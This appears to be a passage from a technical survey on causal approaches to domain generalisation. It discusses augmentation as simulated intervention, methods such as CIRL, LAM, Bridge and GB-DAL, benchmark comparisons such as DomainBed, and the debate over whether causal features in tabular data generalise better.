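*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) explains in causal terms why data augmentation helps in new domains. In its graph, a hidden common cause, such as the country, influences both the domain and the class. The domain determines some features of the image (h_d), such as colour and orientation, and the class determines others (h_y), such as shape.

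Intervening on the domain would break its link with the class, but someone would have to take a cow to the desert before photographing it. Altering the finished photograph can have the same effect if

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

The condition requires that altering an image in software after the camera has produced it (the left side) give the same result as changing h_d first and then taking the picture (the right side). Rotating a photograph by 30° satisfies this, except at the corners of the frame, because a tilted camera would have taken the same picture. Darkening a daytime photograph does not quite satisfy it, because at night the shadows fall differently and street lamps are on.

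In the worked example with cows and camels, the background matched the class in 85% of source photographs, and the estimate of the animal's shape was right 75% of the time. If a program puts every animal on grass or sand at random, the match falls to 50%, the background's weight in the ERM classifier drops from 1.73 to zero, and the classifier uses shape alone. If the developer keeps the original photographs and adds one copy of each with a random background, the background matches in 67.5% of the combined set, and its weight is ln(67.5/32.5) = 0.73. This is less than the shape's weight of 1.10, so the shape decides every label and accuracy in the target rises from 10% to 75%, although the background still affects the classifier's confidence.

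A developer must still choose which alterations to use, and Ilse and colleagues offer a procedure for this:

1. List some candidate alterations. Theirs include changes of brightness, contrast, hue, rotation and scale.
2. For each one, train a network to recognise which source domain an altered image came from.
3. Keep the alteration that makes this network least accurate on held-out images, along with any that do about as well.

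The procedure favours alterations that destroy information about the domain, so when class and domain are correlated, it may also favour alterations that destroy information about the class. Suppose 80% of the photographs from one country show cows and the rest show camels, while in another country the proportions are reversed. A network can then identify the country correctly 80% of the time just by recognising the animal. An alteration that made cows and camels look alike would remove this clue, so it would score well.

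Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot check whether an alteration changes every feature in h_d or leaves h_y unchanged. They argue that an imperfect alteration can still help if it weakens the misleading cue more than the useful one. They report that their procedure outperforms competing methods on three benchmarks.

### When the alterations are complete

Wang and Veitch prove a stronger result for a complete set of label-preserving alterations. They call an alteration *label-preserving* if it has the same effect as changing Z, the hidden variable that affects the image but not the class. For example, if Z is the camera angle, rotating the image by 30° turns X(z), the image at angle z, into X(z + 30). The set is complete if it can produce every version of an image that changing Z could produce.

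With a complete set of label-preserving alterations, a learner can obtain the best counterfactually invariant predictor in two ways. It can train on the original images while requiring φ(X) = φ(t(X)) for every alteration t. Since the alterations connect all the versions of an image, φ must take the same value on all of them, which is the definition of counterfactual invariance. Alternatively, it can run ERM on the altered images, which works because Z no longer carries any information about the class.

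The ERM route also assumes that, once X⊥ and Z are known, the rest of the image adds no information about the class. Suppose a faint lesion on the retina is visible only in bright light. ERM would use the lesion in bright photographs, so its predictions would depend on the lighting. The explicit requirement on φ prevents this, but it also means ignoring the lesion.

The theorem holds for all three of Wang and Veitch's graph families, so a developer with ideal alterations does not need to know whether the class causes the image. Wang and Veitch call such augmentation the gold standard for learning invariant representations. However, this augmentation does not always guarantee accuracy, because in the confounded-outcome family even the best invariant predictor can differ between domains.

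In practice, nobody can list every value of Z, since Z is unknown. Wang and Veitch also cite evidence that networks can memorise a fixed set of distortions and fail on new ones. They still expect an incomplete set to help. For example, varying the brightness of retinal photographs should make a classifier less sensitive to lighting, even if not to camera wear.

A more basic difficulty is that an alteration can be harmless for one class but change the correct label for another. Recolouring a car leaves it a car, but recolouring a bird or a traffic light can change its class. Restricting the alteration to the safe classes links it to those classes. If a program gives odd colours to cars but never to birds, an odd colour becomes evidence that the picture shows a car.

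Wang and Veitch also state that label-preserving augmentation won't hurt generalisation. This claim depends on their assumption that the link between Z and the class is unstable. For the fungi that grow on particular trees, replacing the tree in every picture would remove evidence that may hold in any forest.

### CIRL: mixing the amplitudes of two images

Lv and colleagues apply the idea of an intervention in a method called *causality inspired representation learning* (CIRL). It takes labelled images from several source domains and has three components.

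The first component alters the images with a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. For an image x and another image x′ drawn at random from the source domains, CIRL computes

new amplitude = (1 − λ) · amplitude of x + λ · amplitude of x′

where λ is a random number between zero and a chosen maximum. It then combines the new amplitudes with the original phases of x and converts the result back into an image. Lv and colleagues rely on the observation that phase preserves the high-level meaning of a picture, while amplitude holds low-level statistics.

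The second component compares the features of the original and altered images. For each pair of feature dimensions i and j, let C_ij be the correlation, across a batch, between dimension i in the original images and dimension j in the altered ones. The loss is

½ Σ (C_ij − I_ij)²

where I_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Making C_ii close to 1 means that a feature hardly changes when the amplitudes do. Making the other entries close to zero discourages different features from carrying the same information. With two features, own-correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 and cross-correlations of 0.3 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.09.

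The third component identifies features that contribute little to predicting the label. A small network called a masker selects the most useful features, which make up 60% of the total on PACS. One classifier learns to predict the label from the selected features, and another learns to predict it from the rest. The masker is trained to increase the second classifier's error, while the feature extractor is trained to reduce the error of both, which forces the less useful features to become informative. At test time, the first classifier uses all the features.

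CIRL scored 86.3% on PACS with ResNet-18, compared with 79.9% for ordinary training on the pooled domains. Lv and colleagues also tested CIRL with some components removed.

| Components used | Average accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 79.9% |
| Amplitude mixing | 85.0% |
| Decorrelation of features | 83.1% |
| Amplitude mixing and decorrelation | 85.4% |
| Decorrelation and masker | 84.6% |
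| All three | 86.3% |

Amplitude mixing alone adds 5.1 of the 6.4 points. An earlier method, FACT, uses the same augmentation and scored 85.7%. In three other comparisons (PACS with a larger network, a digit dataset and a dataset of household objects), CIRL beat FACT by 0.5 to 1.0 points.

CIRL therefore assumes that changing the amplitudes can alter X_n and that X_c lies in the phases. This is reasonable for changes in drawing style, which PACS tests, but less so for changes in background. The outlines of trees and dunes depend on phase just as the outline of a camel does, so mixing amplitudes will not replace the dunes behind a camel with a meadow. The amplitudes also include the picture's average colour, so mixing them can alter something that defines the class.

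The causal argument for decorrelating the features is weak, because independent mechanisms do not imply independent variables. Lv and colleagues infer that the causal factors should be independent from the principle that the mechanisms in a causal model are independent of one another. In the example of the weather stations, altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, although the mechanism that cools high places has nothing to do with where people build the stations. Similarly, a giraffe's long neck and long legs both help to identify it, and they nearly always occur together. The loss also closely resembles that of Barlow Twins, which von Kügelgen and colleagues describe as a general method of learning from altered images by pushing a correlation matrix towards the identity. Only the amplitude mixing is arguably an intervention, and FACT does the same mixing.

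### Logit attribution matching: comparing paired images

*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* uses pairs more directly. Its theorem, described earlier, requires a predictor to give the same answer for any two images that share X_c. Its training method, LAM, takes an image, an altered copy and their label, and penalises the network for treating the two images differently.

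The simplest penalty would compare all the features of the two images, as MatchDG and its hybrid version do for their pairs. According to the paper, however, a pair often preserves information about only one class. For example, a program that cuts a cow out of a farmyard photo and pastes it onto a beach may leave out a dog that was standing in the yard. Forcing all the features to match would then teach the network to ignore dogs.

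LAM compares only what each feature contributes to the score of the labelled class. The last layer of a network computes a score, or *logit*, for each class by multiplying each feature f_u by a weight w and adding up the results. For a pair (x, x̃) with label y, the penalty is

Σ_u [f_u(x) · w_uy − f_u(x̃) · w_uy]²

where w_uy is the weight that class y gives to feature u. Suppose two features each have a weight of 1 for "cow", and their values are 3 and 1 in the original and 1 and 3 in the copy. The cow's logit is 4 in both pictures, so a penalty on the logit alone would be zero, but the two pictures reach it by different routes, and LAM's penalty is 8. A third feature that detects dogs might fall from 5 to 0. If its weight for "cow" is zero, it adds nothing to the penalty.

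Training adds this penalty to the usual classification loss. The penalty pushes the network to give large weights to features that the alteration doesn't change, and to make features that already have large weights change less under the alteration.

The paper tests LAM on five datasets, with alterations designed for each. It measures accuracy on all of them except iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, for which it uses an F1 score that gives every species equal weight.

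| Dataset | Alteration | ERM | ERM with altered images added | LAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Black background | 83.3 | 86.0 | 88.1 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles) | Background replaced | 95.3 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| PACS | Photographs redrawn in other styles | 82.8 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| iWildCam | Animals pasted into scenes from other sites | 30.2 | 36.5 | 41.2 |
| Camelyon (tumour slides) | Stain colours varied | 65.2 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
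| Average | | 71.4 | 78.7 | 81.1 |

Of the average gain of 9.7 points, 7.3 come from adding the altered images and 2.4 from LAM. The largest gain is on Camelyon, where the developers knew that hospitals stain tissue differently and altered the staining in the images. With generic alterations such as rotation and resizing, adding the images alone gave an average of 76.6, and LAM raised it to 78.2. The PACS result calls for some caution because the image generator that redrew the photographs had already been trained on many drawings and paintings, so the held-out style was not entirely new to the training process.

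A further test, which added a small picture of another animal to the background of every iWildCam image, supports the argument about the dog. Four methods that match all the features, logits or probabilities scored between 23.9 and 26.3, while simply adding the altered images scored 28.2 and LAM scored 29.8. This problem does not arise on Camelyon, which has only two classes, and two of the four methods did better than LAM there.

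The quality and number of the pairs matter too. With altered copies of about 5% of the ImageNet-9 training images, LAM scored 88.1% when a good program cut out the objects, 86.6% with a worse one and 85.9% with rectangular boxes. With copies of all the training images, LAM scored 90.4%, compared with 87.8% for adding the copies without pairing them.

LAM can alter any part of X_n that its pairs alter, which makes its causal assumptions unusually easy to inspect. On iWildCam, the program pasted animals only into scenes from places where the same species sometimes appears. This removed the link between an animal and a particular camera site but kept some of the link to its habitat, which may be useful evidence at new sites.

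A predictor can have a penalty of zero without being causal-invariant. Suppose an image of a cow has a "cow" logit of 4 on both grass and sand, but a "camel" logit of 1 on grass and 5 on sand. With only these two classes, the probability of "cow" falls from 95% to 27%, yet the penalty for this pair is zero because it ignores the "camel" logit. Pairs that show camels reduce this danger indirectly, since they discourage the model from using the ground to compute the "camel" logit. The causal theory justifies using the pairs, but the way LAM uses them is a practical compromise.

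### Bridge: a front-door adjustment inside the network

*Bridge* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alters the features instead of the images. The paper studies object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names it. In one example, a detector labels a bicycle as a rider because there are people nearby. The paper attributes such errors to a hidden variable Z that influences both the image X and the label Y, such as lighting or which objects tend to appear together.

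To remove its influence, they use Pearl's *front-door adjustment*, which can measure the effect of X on Y without any data on Z. In the textbook illustration, X is smoking, Y is cancer, and Z is a gene that might promote both. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, one can measure how smoking affects tar, then how tar affects cancer among people with the same smoking habits, and combine the two. With M for the tar, the formula is

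P(Y given do(X)) = Σ_M P(M given X) · Σ_X′ P(Y given X′, M) · P(X′)

The inner sum averages over the smoking habits X′ of the whole population.

Hong and colleagues do not compute these sums. They use an approximation that replaces them with the average of X′ and the average of M, and estimate both inside the network:

1. A large pretrained vision model, whose weights stay fixed, turns the image into a map of features.
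2. A small convolutional layer computes M from this map.
3. A set of learned vectors, called sample queries, determines how much weight each location in the map gets.
4. A projection keeps only the part of the features that a small number of learned basis vectors can express.
5. The detector receives the sum of the filtered features, the filtered M and M itself.

The whole system learns from the ordinary detection loss.

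The name "front-door adjustment" does not fit these steps well. The formula needs cases where the same M occurs with different values of X, such as people who have tar in their lungs but do not smoke. Here M is a fixed function of the features, so each image has only one M, and P(Y given X′, M) is undefined for most combinations. Any trace of Z in the features can also pass into M. The average of X′ over all images should be the same for every input image, but Bridge's estimate is a filtered version of the current image. The standard graph also has no arrow from X to Y, so P(Y given do(X)) equals P(Y), and the adjustment would estimate an effect that does not exist.

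Hong and colleagues acknowledge a narrower limitation, which is that they approximate the averages because exact solutions are intractable.

The method improves detection. The table shows results for models trained on 2,975 street scenes and tested on foggy versions of similar scenes. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds and correctly names objects without false alarms.

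| Pretrained model | Without Bridge | With the basis vectors | With basis vectors and sample queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 57.7 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| SAM | 45.8 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 51.8 | 53.1 | 53.6 |

Most of each gain comes from the basis vectors, which compress the features. DINOv3 did best with one-eighth as many basis vectors as original feature dimensions. Hong and colleagues also tried an earlier way of building a front-door adjustment into a network. With DINOv3, it raised the score on two benchmarks and lowered it on three, whereas Bridge raised the score on all five. Compression explains these results more easily than the removal of a hidden common cause does, because compression discards detail that the detector cannot learn to use well from a small training set. Bridge is based on the assumption that the discarded detail belongs to X_n, but its loss distinguishes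 background from object only by how well each predicts the source labels.

### GB-DAL: domains found by clustering

*Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting for Domain Generalization* proposes a dataset splitting method that also works on features, but is meant to discover the domain factor. The paper's example is a collection of street scenes in which most cars are white. The whole collection has a single domain label, so comparing domains cannot reveal that colour varies within it.

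The method, GB-DAL, forms its groups by clustering the features of whole images and image regions with a standard algorithm. It then trains the features as DANN does, with these groups in place of the original domain labels. The total loss is the detection loss plus a weighted penalty for features from which the group can be predicted. The method also adds copies of the training images with tiny pixel changes, calculated to push the detector towards a random label. People cannot see these changes, so the paper counts them as simulated non-causal factors.

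One test used foggy street scenes and BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, as the sources and Cityscapes as the target. ERM scored 37.2, ordinary domain-adversarial training 35.6 and GB-DAL 42.3, or 44.9 with the altered copies. The target closely resembled one of the sources, because the foggy scenes are Cityscapes pictures with artificial fog. When BDD100K was the target, ERM scored 24.8, adversarial training 25.1 and GB-DAL without the altered copies 26.4.

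GB-DAL assumes that clusters of features correspond to values of X_n. The paper supports this by clustering pictures of cars and finding that the groups reflect the cars' surroundings, such as a road or a crowd. But every picture shows a car, so the groups could not have reflected the class. In the detector, the clustering covers every region of a street scene, and a group might instead consist of cars, pedestrians or sky. Hiding such a group would remove information that the detector needs. The tiny pixel changes are more plausibly interventions on X_n, since they leave the object unchanged, but a network that learns to ignore them does not learn from this to ignore a snow-covered road.

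## Whether causal methods and causal features generalise better

If the standard graph describes real data, a classifier that relies on the causal factor X_c should do better in a new domain than one trained by ERM, at least when the link between background and class changes enough. Researchers have tested this prediction on images by comparing causal training methods with ERM. They have also tested it on tabular data, where possible causes such as age and education have their own columns, by comparing models that use only those columns with models that use every column.

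### Equal tuning in DomainBed

By 2020, many papers had reported improvements over ERM, but their datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings differed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under the same conditions. The 2021 version covers 14 methods and seven image datasets. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in total.

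When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-out images from the source domains, ERM averaged 66.6% accuracy in the target domains, IRM 65.4%, DANN 66.1% and CORAL, the best method, 67.5%. No improvement over ERM was statistically significant. The researchers also conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of their three ways of choosing settings, but CORAL did when they left out one source domain at a time, averaging 65.0% to ERM's 63.2%. The causal graph does not justify CORAL, the strongest alternative to ERM, because CORAL aims at domain invariance, which X_c does not generally satisfy.

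The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the five datasets of photographs and drawings from 58.0% to 63.3%. In its discussion of DomainBed, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation.

The methods nearly tie with ERM partly because most of them add a penalty to ERM's loss. They behave like ERM when the penalty's weight is close to zero, so careful tuning can always bring them close to ERM's accuracy. DomainBed therefore shows only that the penalties rarely helped on these datasets. They might still help on others, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their claim in the same way.

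### The 2025 comparison by Vuong and colleagues

Vuong and colleagues compare their method, SRA, with earlier ones on five of the DomainBed datasets. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, OfficeHome shows household objects in four styles, Terra Incognita contains the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues, and DomainNet is a large collection of photographs and drawings. The table shows part of their results as printed.

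| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 83.5% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 33.9% | 61.6% |
| DANN | 78.6% | 83.6% | 65.9% | 46.7% | 38.3% | 62.6% |
| SRA | 76.4% | 86.3% | 66.4% | 49.5% | 44.5% | 64.6% |
| SWAD | 79.1% | 88.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| SWAD with IRM | 78.8% | 88.1% | 70.4% | 49.6% | 39.9% | 65.4% |
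| SWAD with SRA | 79.4% | 88.7% | 72.1% | 51.6% | 47.6% | 67.9% |

The 73.5% for ERM on VLCS is almost certainly a misprint for 77.5%, the figure Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report. The five printed ERM scores average 62.5%, but with 77.5% they average 63.3%, as the table states. The other figures for ERM, IRM and DANN match DomainBed's exactly, so the table compares a new method with results from several years earlier.

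SRA beats all the baselines in Vuong and colleagues' table on three of the five datasets (PACS, Terra Incognita and DomainNet), although they write that it does so on all five. On VLCS it is behind IRM and DANN, and behind ERM too once the misprint is corrected. On OfficeHome it is 0.1 points behind ERM. The table omits CORAL, whose DomainBed scores on these five datasets average 64.6%, the same as SRA's.

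SWAD, a method by Cha and colleagues that averages a network's weights over many points in a training run, gives the largest improvement. It scores 3.6 points above ERM without using a causal graph. Adding IRM to SWAD lowers the average by 1.5 points. Nearly all of that loss comes from DomainNet, as does most of IRM's deficit against ordinary ERM, so IRM's low average reflects that dataset more than the method's general performance.

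### How a constraint can discard the causal factor

Vuong and colleagues explain these results by separating what a classifier *must* do to be optimal in every domain from what would *guarantee* that it is. They give two necessary conditions:

1. The classifier is optimal in every source domain.
2. The representation keeps all the information about X_c that the classifier needs in any domain. If the representation loses some of it, no final layer can restore it.

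The second condition guarantees only that a suitable final layer exists. A representation that records both the animal and the ground meets this condition, but the final layer may still use the ground.

To guarantee success, the classifier must meet the first condition and at least one of three others. One is that its representation is the same for all images that share X_c, while still predicting the label as well as X_c does. Another is that the source domains together contain every combination of X_c and X_n. The last is that the classifier is also optimal on copies of the source images altered in every way that preserves X_c. The guarantee assumes that the image reveals enough about X_c and that the source domains cover all values of X_c.

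Three or four source domains are too few to check whether one of these further conditions holds. Methods instead use penalties that push the network towards satisfying one, but these penalties can rule out good classifiers as well as bad ones.

Aligning representations across domains can violate the first condition. Vuong and colleagues cite a bound for two domains:

distance between class proportions ≤ distance between representations + loss in domain 1 + loss in domain 2

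When the two distributions of representations are identical, this gives the earlier limit for domain invariance, where the error rates in countries with 80% and 20% cows added up to at least 0.6.

SRA avoids this conflict by aligning representations only among images that receive the same predicted class probabilities. If the predictions are optimal in every source domain, each group of such images has the same class proportions across those domains, and the left side of the bound is zero. SRA averages two points more than DANN, as expected from the diagnosis, but more than half of that net gain comes from DomainNet.

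Compression can violate the second condition. Some methods, including a variant of IRM by Ahuja and colleagues, compress the representation by penalising how much information it keeps about the image. If every cow in the source domains stands on grass and every camel on sand, one bit is enough to label all the photographs, and that bit could equally encode the ground or the animal. A similar penalty removed all of ERM's errors in the earlier synthetic test by Ahuja and colleagues, but Vuong and colleagues argue that compression is safe only when one of the conditions that guarantee success also holds.

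They tested this on PACS by increasing the weight of the compression penalty.

| Penalty weight | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 89.8% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 87.9% | 82.2% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 44.1% | 75.8% |

Accuracy on sketches falls by almost half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changes. This fits the theory, since a sketch offers little information to a network that has kept only colour and texture. But a strong penalty can also stop a network from fitting the source data, which would violate the first condition instead, and we can't tell which happened from target accuracy alone. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism of standard evaluations in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* and propose splitting the error into components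 with different causes.

Vuong and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that averaging works because different versions of a network pick up different features, so together they keep more of X_c. Averaging the predictions of several SRA networks trained with SWAD raised the score from 67.9% to 68.6%. Most other theories of averaging concern the shape of the loss function, and the higher scores fit those theories too.

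### Causal features in tables

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested causal features directly on 16 classification tasks, including predicting diabetes, income, voting and death in hospital, each with data from several domains. Because the columns have familiar meanings, they could judge which were causal with the help of published research and a medical practitioner.

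They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The larger *arguably causal* group adds features that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect the target. A feature is *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

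| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models of many types, from decision trees to neural networks, and chose their settings using only data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the best accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, within statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models that used only the causal features did little more than predict the most common class.

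Nastl and Hardt found that the lower accuracy of causal features generally did not come with a smaller drop in accuracy between domains. In 7 tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the features than with the causal ones. It was smaller with the causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the most common class. In 15 tasks, the drops with all the features and with the arguably causal ones were indistinguishable.

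Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. Models using only these features did no better than always predicting the most common class in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Methods such as IRM require two or more training domains, which eight tasks had. No causal method improved on an ordinary model with the arguably causal features in any of those eight. Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms that search for causes in the data. Invariant causal prediction, developed by Peters and colleagues, found causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect.

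To check that a few wrongly sorted features had not decided the result, Nastl and Hardt removed and added features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The one exception was a task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where accuracy in the new domain rose when they removed the feature for the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not favour causal features.

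### What the theory promised

The theorem behind causal prediction requires *all* the direct causes of the target, and five columns out of 7,491 are unlikely to include every cause of death in hospital, so the result does not refute the theorem. The sets of arguably causal features probably omit fewer causes, which makes them a fairer comparison, and their disadvantage is smaller.

The theorem also concerns only the worst case, so a predictor that uses more features can perform better under a milder shift. Nastl and Hardt found in simulations that causal features performed better only when the shift was strong. They conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, and that its supporters should now provide real datasets where it helps.

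They also suggest why using all the features works. If one domain is a reweighted version of another, and the weights depend only on the features, the best classifier in the first is also the best in the second. If the weights also depend on the label, the best classifier can change. For example, the scan shadow described earlier makes illness likely in a hospital where half the patients are ill, but not in one where only one in ten is.

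### Stable features and causal features

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the chosen features were not stable. For the three tasks with the largest gaps between the causal features and all the features, they examined Nastl and Hardt's published plots of how much each feature's relationship with the target changes between domains. For income, the relationship changed a great deal for place of birth and race, which Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal. For public health insurance, it also changed a great deal for age and difficulties with memory and sight. It hardly changed for many non-causal features.

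On this account, models that used all the features did well because some of the non-causal features were stable. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or hidden variables distorted the relationships.

A feature's plot can also be unstable even if the feature was classified correctly. Under the causal principle, the target has a stable distribution given all its direct causes together, but not necessarily given each one separately. Suppose a harvest depends on fertility and rain, and fertile fields are wetter in one region but drier in another. The average harvest for a given fertility then differs between the regions, although fertility is a cause and crops grow in the same way in both.

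Machlanski and colleagues support their argument with a simulation. A target y depends on a feature x, which they call causal, and on several features r, which they call non-causal:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

In training, s is 1. When s is also 1 in the test, a regression on all the features wins, and when s is −1, a regression on x alone wins. The point where the advantage changes hands is easy to calculate if x and r are independent and the training set is large. Let V be the variance of b·r, and let the noise have variance 1. In the test, the error variances are

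x alone: s²V + 1

all features: (1 − s)²V + 1

The regression on x alone is better only if s is below ½. Ignoring the non-causal features therefore helps only if they lose more than half of their effect, but the effect does not have to reverse.

The simulation shows the value of using stable features more than the value of using causal ones. Since r appears in the equation that generates y, r would be a cause of y in a structural causal model, with an effect that changes between domains. If r were stable and x were not, the same calculation would apply, and a regression on r alone could predict best.

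The two sides therefore agree on more than the exchange suggests. Nastl and Hardt say that the theory's assumptions fail in their data, and Machlanski and colleagues give reasons why. The reply is right that the study did not test features known to have stable relationships with the target variable. But this offers little help to someone building a predictor, who cannot check whether a relationship is stable in the target domain without data from it. They can compare source domains, but only half of the 16 tasks have enough of them to do so.

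### Hidden confounders

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues give a more specific explanation in *When Shift Happens* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026). They argue that a hidden variable U often influences both the features X and the target Y, and that its distribution changes between domains. P(Y given X) and P(X given Y) can then both change, so neither of the usual invariance conditions holds.

For example, suppose sicker patients receive higher doses of a drug, and a recovery score equals 50 + dose − 2 × severity. In one hospital, severity is 10 and doses average 10, so the average score is 40. In a second hospital, severity is 20 and doses average 20, so the average score is 30. Within each hospital, one more unit of the drug raises the score by one point. If doses have a variance of 1 within each hospital, a regression on the pooled data gives a slope of about −0.92, as if the drug were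 harmful. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found the reversal with ordinary regression and similar behaviour with IRM and two related methods.

Reddy and colleagues propose adding information that stands in for U. In the example, the average dose in a hospital equals the severity there, so the score is exactly 50 + dose − 2 × average dose. A regression with both terms recovers the right slope. But using the average dose in a new hospital requires a batch of its records, which makes the task closer to domain adaptation. They also propose using other features of the same patient that are informative about U, which doesn't require a batch. A non-causal feature can then help because it partly reveals the hidden cause, which may explain some of Nastl and Hardt's results.

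In their ICLR slides, Reddy and colleagues report the accuracy of five methods in new domains, using Nastl and Hardt's feature groups. The methods include XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, and Group DRO, which minimises the loss in the group of training examples where it is highest.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
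| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strictly causal features perform worst in every row, but for three of the five methods the arguably causal features do slightly better than the full set. The advantage of using all the features is therefore less uniform than Nastl and Hardt's main result suggests, since they compared the best models for each group of features. IRM and VREx do much worse than ordinary training with every group.

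### Whether the benchmarks test the theory

A causal method can beat ERM only if relying on the background hurts ERM's performance in the target domain. The worked example with cows and camels shows how much must change for this to happen.

| Classifier relies on | Source domains | Target where the background matches 80% of the time | Target where it matches 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
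| Background | 85% | 80% | 10% |

In the first target, the correlation has weakened, but the background is still the better cue, so ERM would score higher there even if the causal graph were correct. The causal classifier does better only if the background matches the class less than 75% of the time.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks resemble the first target. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if it does not include changes in spurious correlations that harm a model relying on them. A warning sign is *accuracy on the line*, a strong tendency for models that are more accurate in the source domains to be more accurate in the target as well. The first target in the table fits this pattern, since the background classifier is more accurate both there and in the sources,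 but the second target does not.

Salaudeen and colleagues prove that the pattern should disappear when a benchmark can reveal reliance on spurious features. They found it in most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of more realistic tasks. Stanford HAI's article about the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives an example where relying on such features is dangerous. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss patients who have not yet been treated.

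Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, wrote in the first version of their paper that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the relationship between image and label. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced the synthetic dog pictures described earlier, likewise says that the other DomainBed datasets are not about spurious correlations. Ye and colleagues also found that PACS and the wildlife photographs mainly contain new backgrounds and styles, not changed correlations.

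Yet a benchmark that is misspecified for one purpose can be informative for another. If ERM does best on a representative set of new hospitals, a developer who wants high average accuracy should use ERM. Keeping only the datasets where ERM fails would test whether causal methods work as intended, but would not show how often developers need them. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which could provide harmful shifts that no researcher designed.

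Average accuracy can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched within target datasets for groups of examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks and report that some contained more than half of the target examples. Such a search could pick out unusual examples by chance, but they found that the examples within a group had related meanings, which makes chance a less likely explanation. If they are right, accuracy on the line across a whole dataset does not prove that spurious correlations are harmless there.

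### Pretrained networks

Pretraining makes image benchmarks harder to interpret, because a held-out domain may not be new to the network. Most studies start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet's photographs. Behnam and Wang kept such a network fixed and trained only the layers after it. On PACS, ERM scored 93.2% when photographs were held out, but 37.6% when sketches were. They note that the photographs resemble ImageNet's, so the choice of training method hardly matters when photographs are held out.

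The causal method SaCRL raised average accuracy by 2.1 points on PACS, 3.1 on OfficeHome and 4.2 on VLCS. The network was kept fixed, which makes it clearer that the gains come from the training objective. But with a fixed network, ERM reached only 62.2% on PACS, far below its 85.5% in DomainBed, where training adjusted the whole network. SaCRL's gains may not hold when the whole network is trained.

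*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends replacing the usual supervised pretraining with pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and testing on several target domains at once. The older protocol is still in use. For example, *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) evaluates a new method on the same five DomainBed datasets with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

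### When the correlation reverses

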